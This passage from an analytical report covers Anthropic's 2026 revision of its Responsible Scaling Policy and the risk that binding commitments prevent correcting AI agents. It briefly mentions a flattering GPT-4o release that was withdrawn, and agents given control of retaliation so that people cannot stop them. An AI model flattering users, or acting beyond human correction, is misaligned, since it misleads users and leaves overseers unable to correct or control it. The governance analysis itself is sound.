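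In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's main reason is that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The announcement by Anthropic (2026) adds three difficulties:

- It was often unclear whether a model had passed a threshold. Quick tests could no longer show that biological risks were low, but longer studies had not shown that they were high.
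- Governments had acted slowly and now put more weight on competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had judged its top level of security "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, argues more broadly in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had thought, and that a bad one can force a company to do things that don't improve safety. The old policy may also have discouraged honesty. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause.

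The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Its first version allowed exceptions in an extreme emergency, and from October 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent ones. The company could also revise the policy. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people relied on the promise and that breaking it makes future trust harder, including between AI companies and governments. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them.

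Neither critic thinks Anthropic should pause just because it once said it would. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it, but wants people to hold the company accountable for having made the promise. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had broken the old rule. Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, also came to see the revision more favourably. They prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, though they worry that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

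Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has clear evidence that it leads on a highly capable model, it will delay that model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors have strong safeguards, it will match them. These promises require less of Anthropic when others are reckless, so they should be easier to keep. But Anthropic usually has to judge for itself whether the conditions apply, and it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

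Anthropic both made the original promise and withdrew it, which fits Jervis's point that leaders cannot bind even their own future choices. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. No outsider has to agree, and nobody held a deposit that Anthropic would forfeit by withdrawing the promise. Anthropic lost some of its reputation, but it evidently thought that keeping the promise would be worse. The policy's public version history (Anthropic, 2026) lists three more revisions by the end of May, one of which clarified that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

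Anthropic used that freedom in November, when it postponed the first stage of training its next model from that month to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco's (2026) *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* instead describes a pause in the general release of new models, but HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* also reports that the company postponed training.

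The delay is evidence that a company can drop a promise to slow down and still be willing to slow down. How costly the signal was is less clear. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But HuffPost Greece reports that Anthropic's shares were up 8 per cent, so investors do not seem to have been alarmed, though other news may have affected the price. Mowshowitz had said he would admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, and people could reasonably disagree about whether six weeks is enough.

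He also wrote that he had more hope for stands that AI companies take now than for stands they say they will take later. Others can infer something from the delay about Anthropic's intentions in late 2026, but much less about what it will do in 2028, when it may have different leaders or be further behind its competitors.

### When a binding promise prevents a correction

Karnofsky's worry about rigid promises also applies to AI agents. If OpenAI had made a binding promise not to change GPT-4o for a year, it could not have withdrawn the flattering version it released in April 2025.

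Whether to freeze an agent depends on how good it is now and how good its principal's updates are likely to be. In the earlier example, the principal makes five updates a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of creating a harmful flaw and a 50 per cent chance of repairing one. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent already has a harmful flaw when the parties sign a year-long deal, freezing it keeps the chance at 10 per cent, while updating it lowers the chance to about 2 per cent by the end of the year. If careful testing has already cut the chance to 0.5 per cent, updates would raise it to nearly 2 per cent, so the parties should freeze the agent.

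The comparison changes when the principal has little interest in repairs. If each update has only a 2 per cent chance of fixing a harmful agent, the 10 per cent risk rises to about 13 per cent over the year, so freezing is better even for an agent that nobody has tested very well. This calculation leaves out the danger that outsiders will discover a frozen agent's weaknesses and exploit them for the rest of the year.

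Rigidity is far more dangerous when agents make threats. Hammond and colleagues cite the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders were dead or disabled. The threat was credible largely because people would have had little chance to stop the system, so they could hardly have corrected a mistake either. Hammond and colleagues worry that principals will give AI agents control of such decisions to make their threats credible, and may even race to commit themselves before their rivals do.

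Allowing people to intervene does not guarantee that they will. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft in Iraq and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system, but trusted it.

Hammond and colleagues suggest studying agents that can renegotiate their commitments fairly when circumstances change. For ordinary trade, it may be enough for the principal to put down a deposit and leave the agent open to correction. But a penalty for switching off an agent would discourage its principal from stopping one that had gone wrong. The bakeries could avoid this by making the deposit depend only on whether the flour orders arrive. The second firm could then switch off a faulty agent, have an employee place the orders and keep its $20,000.
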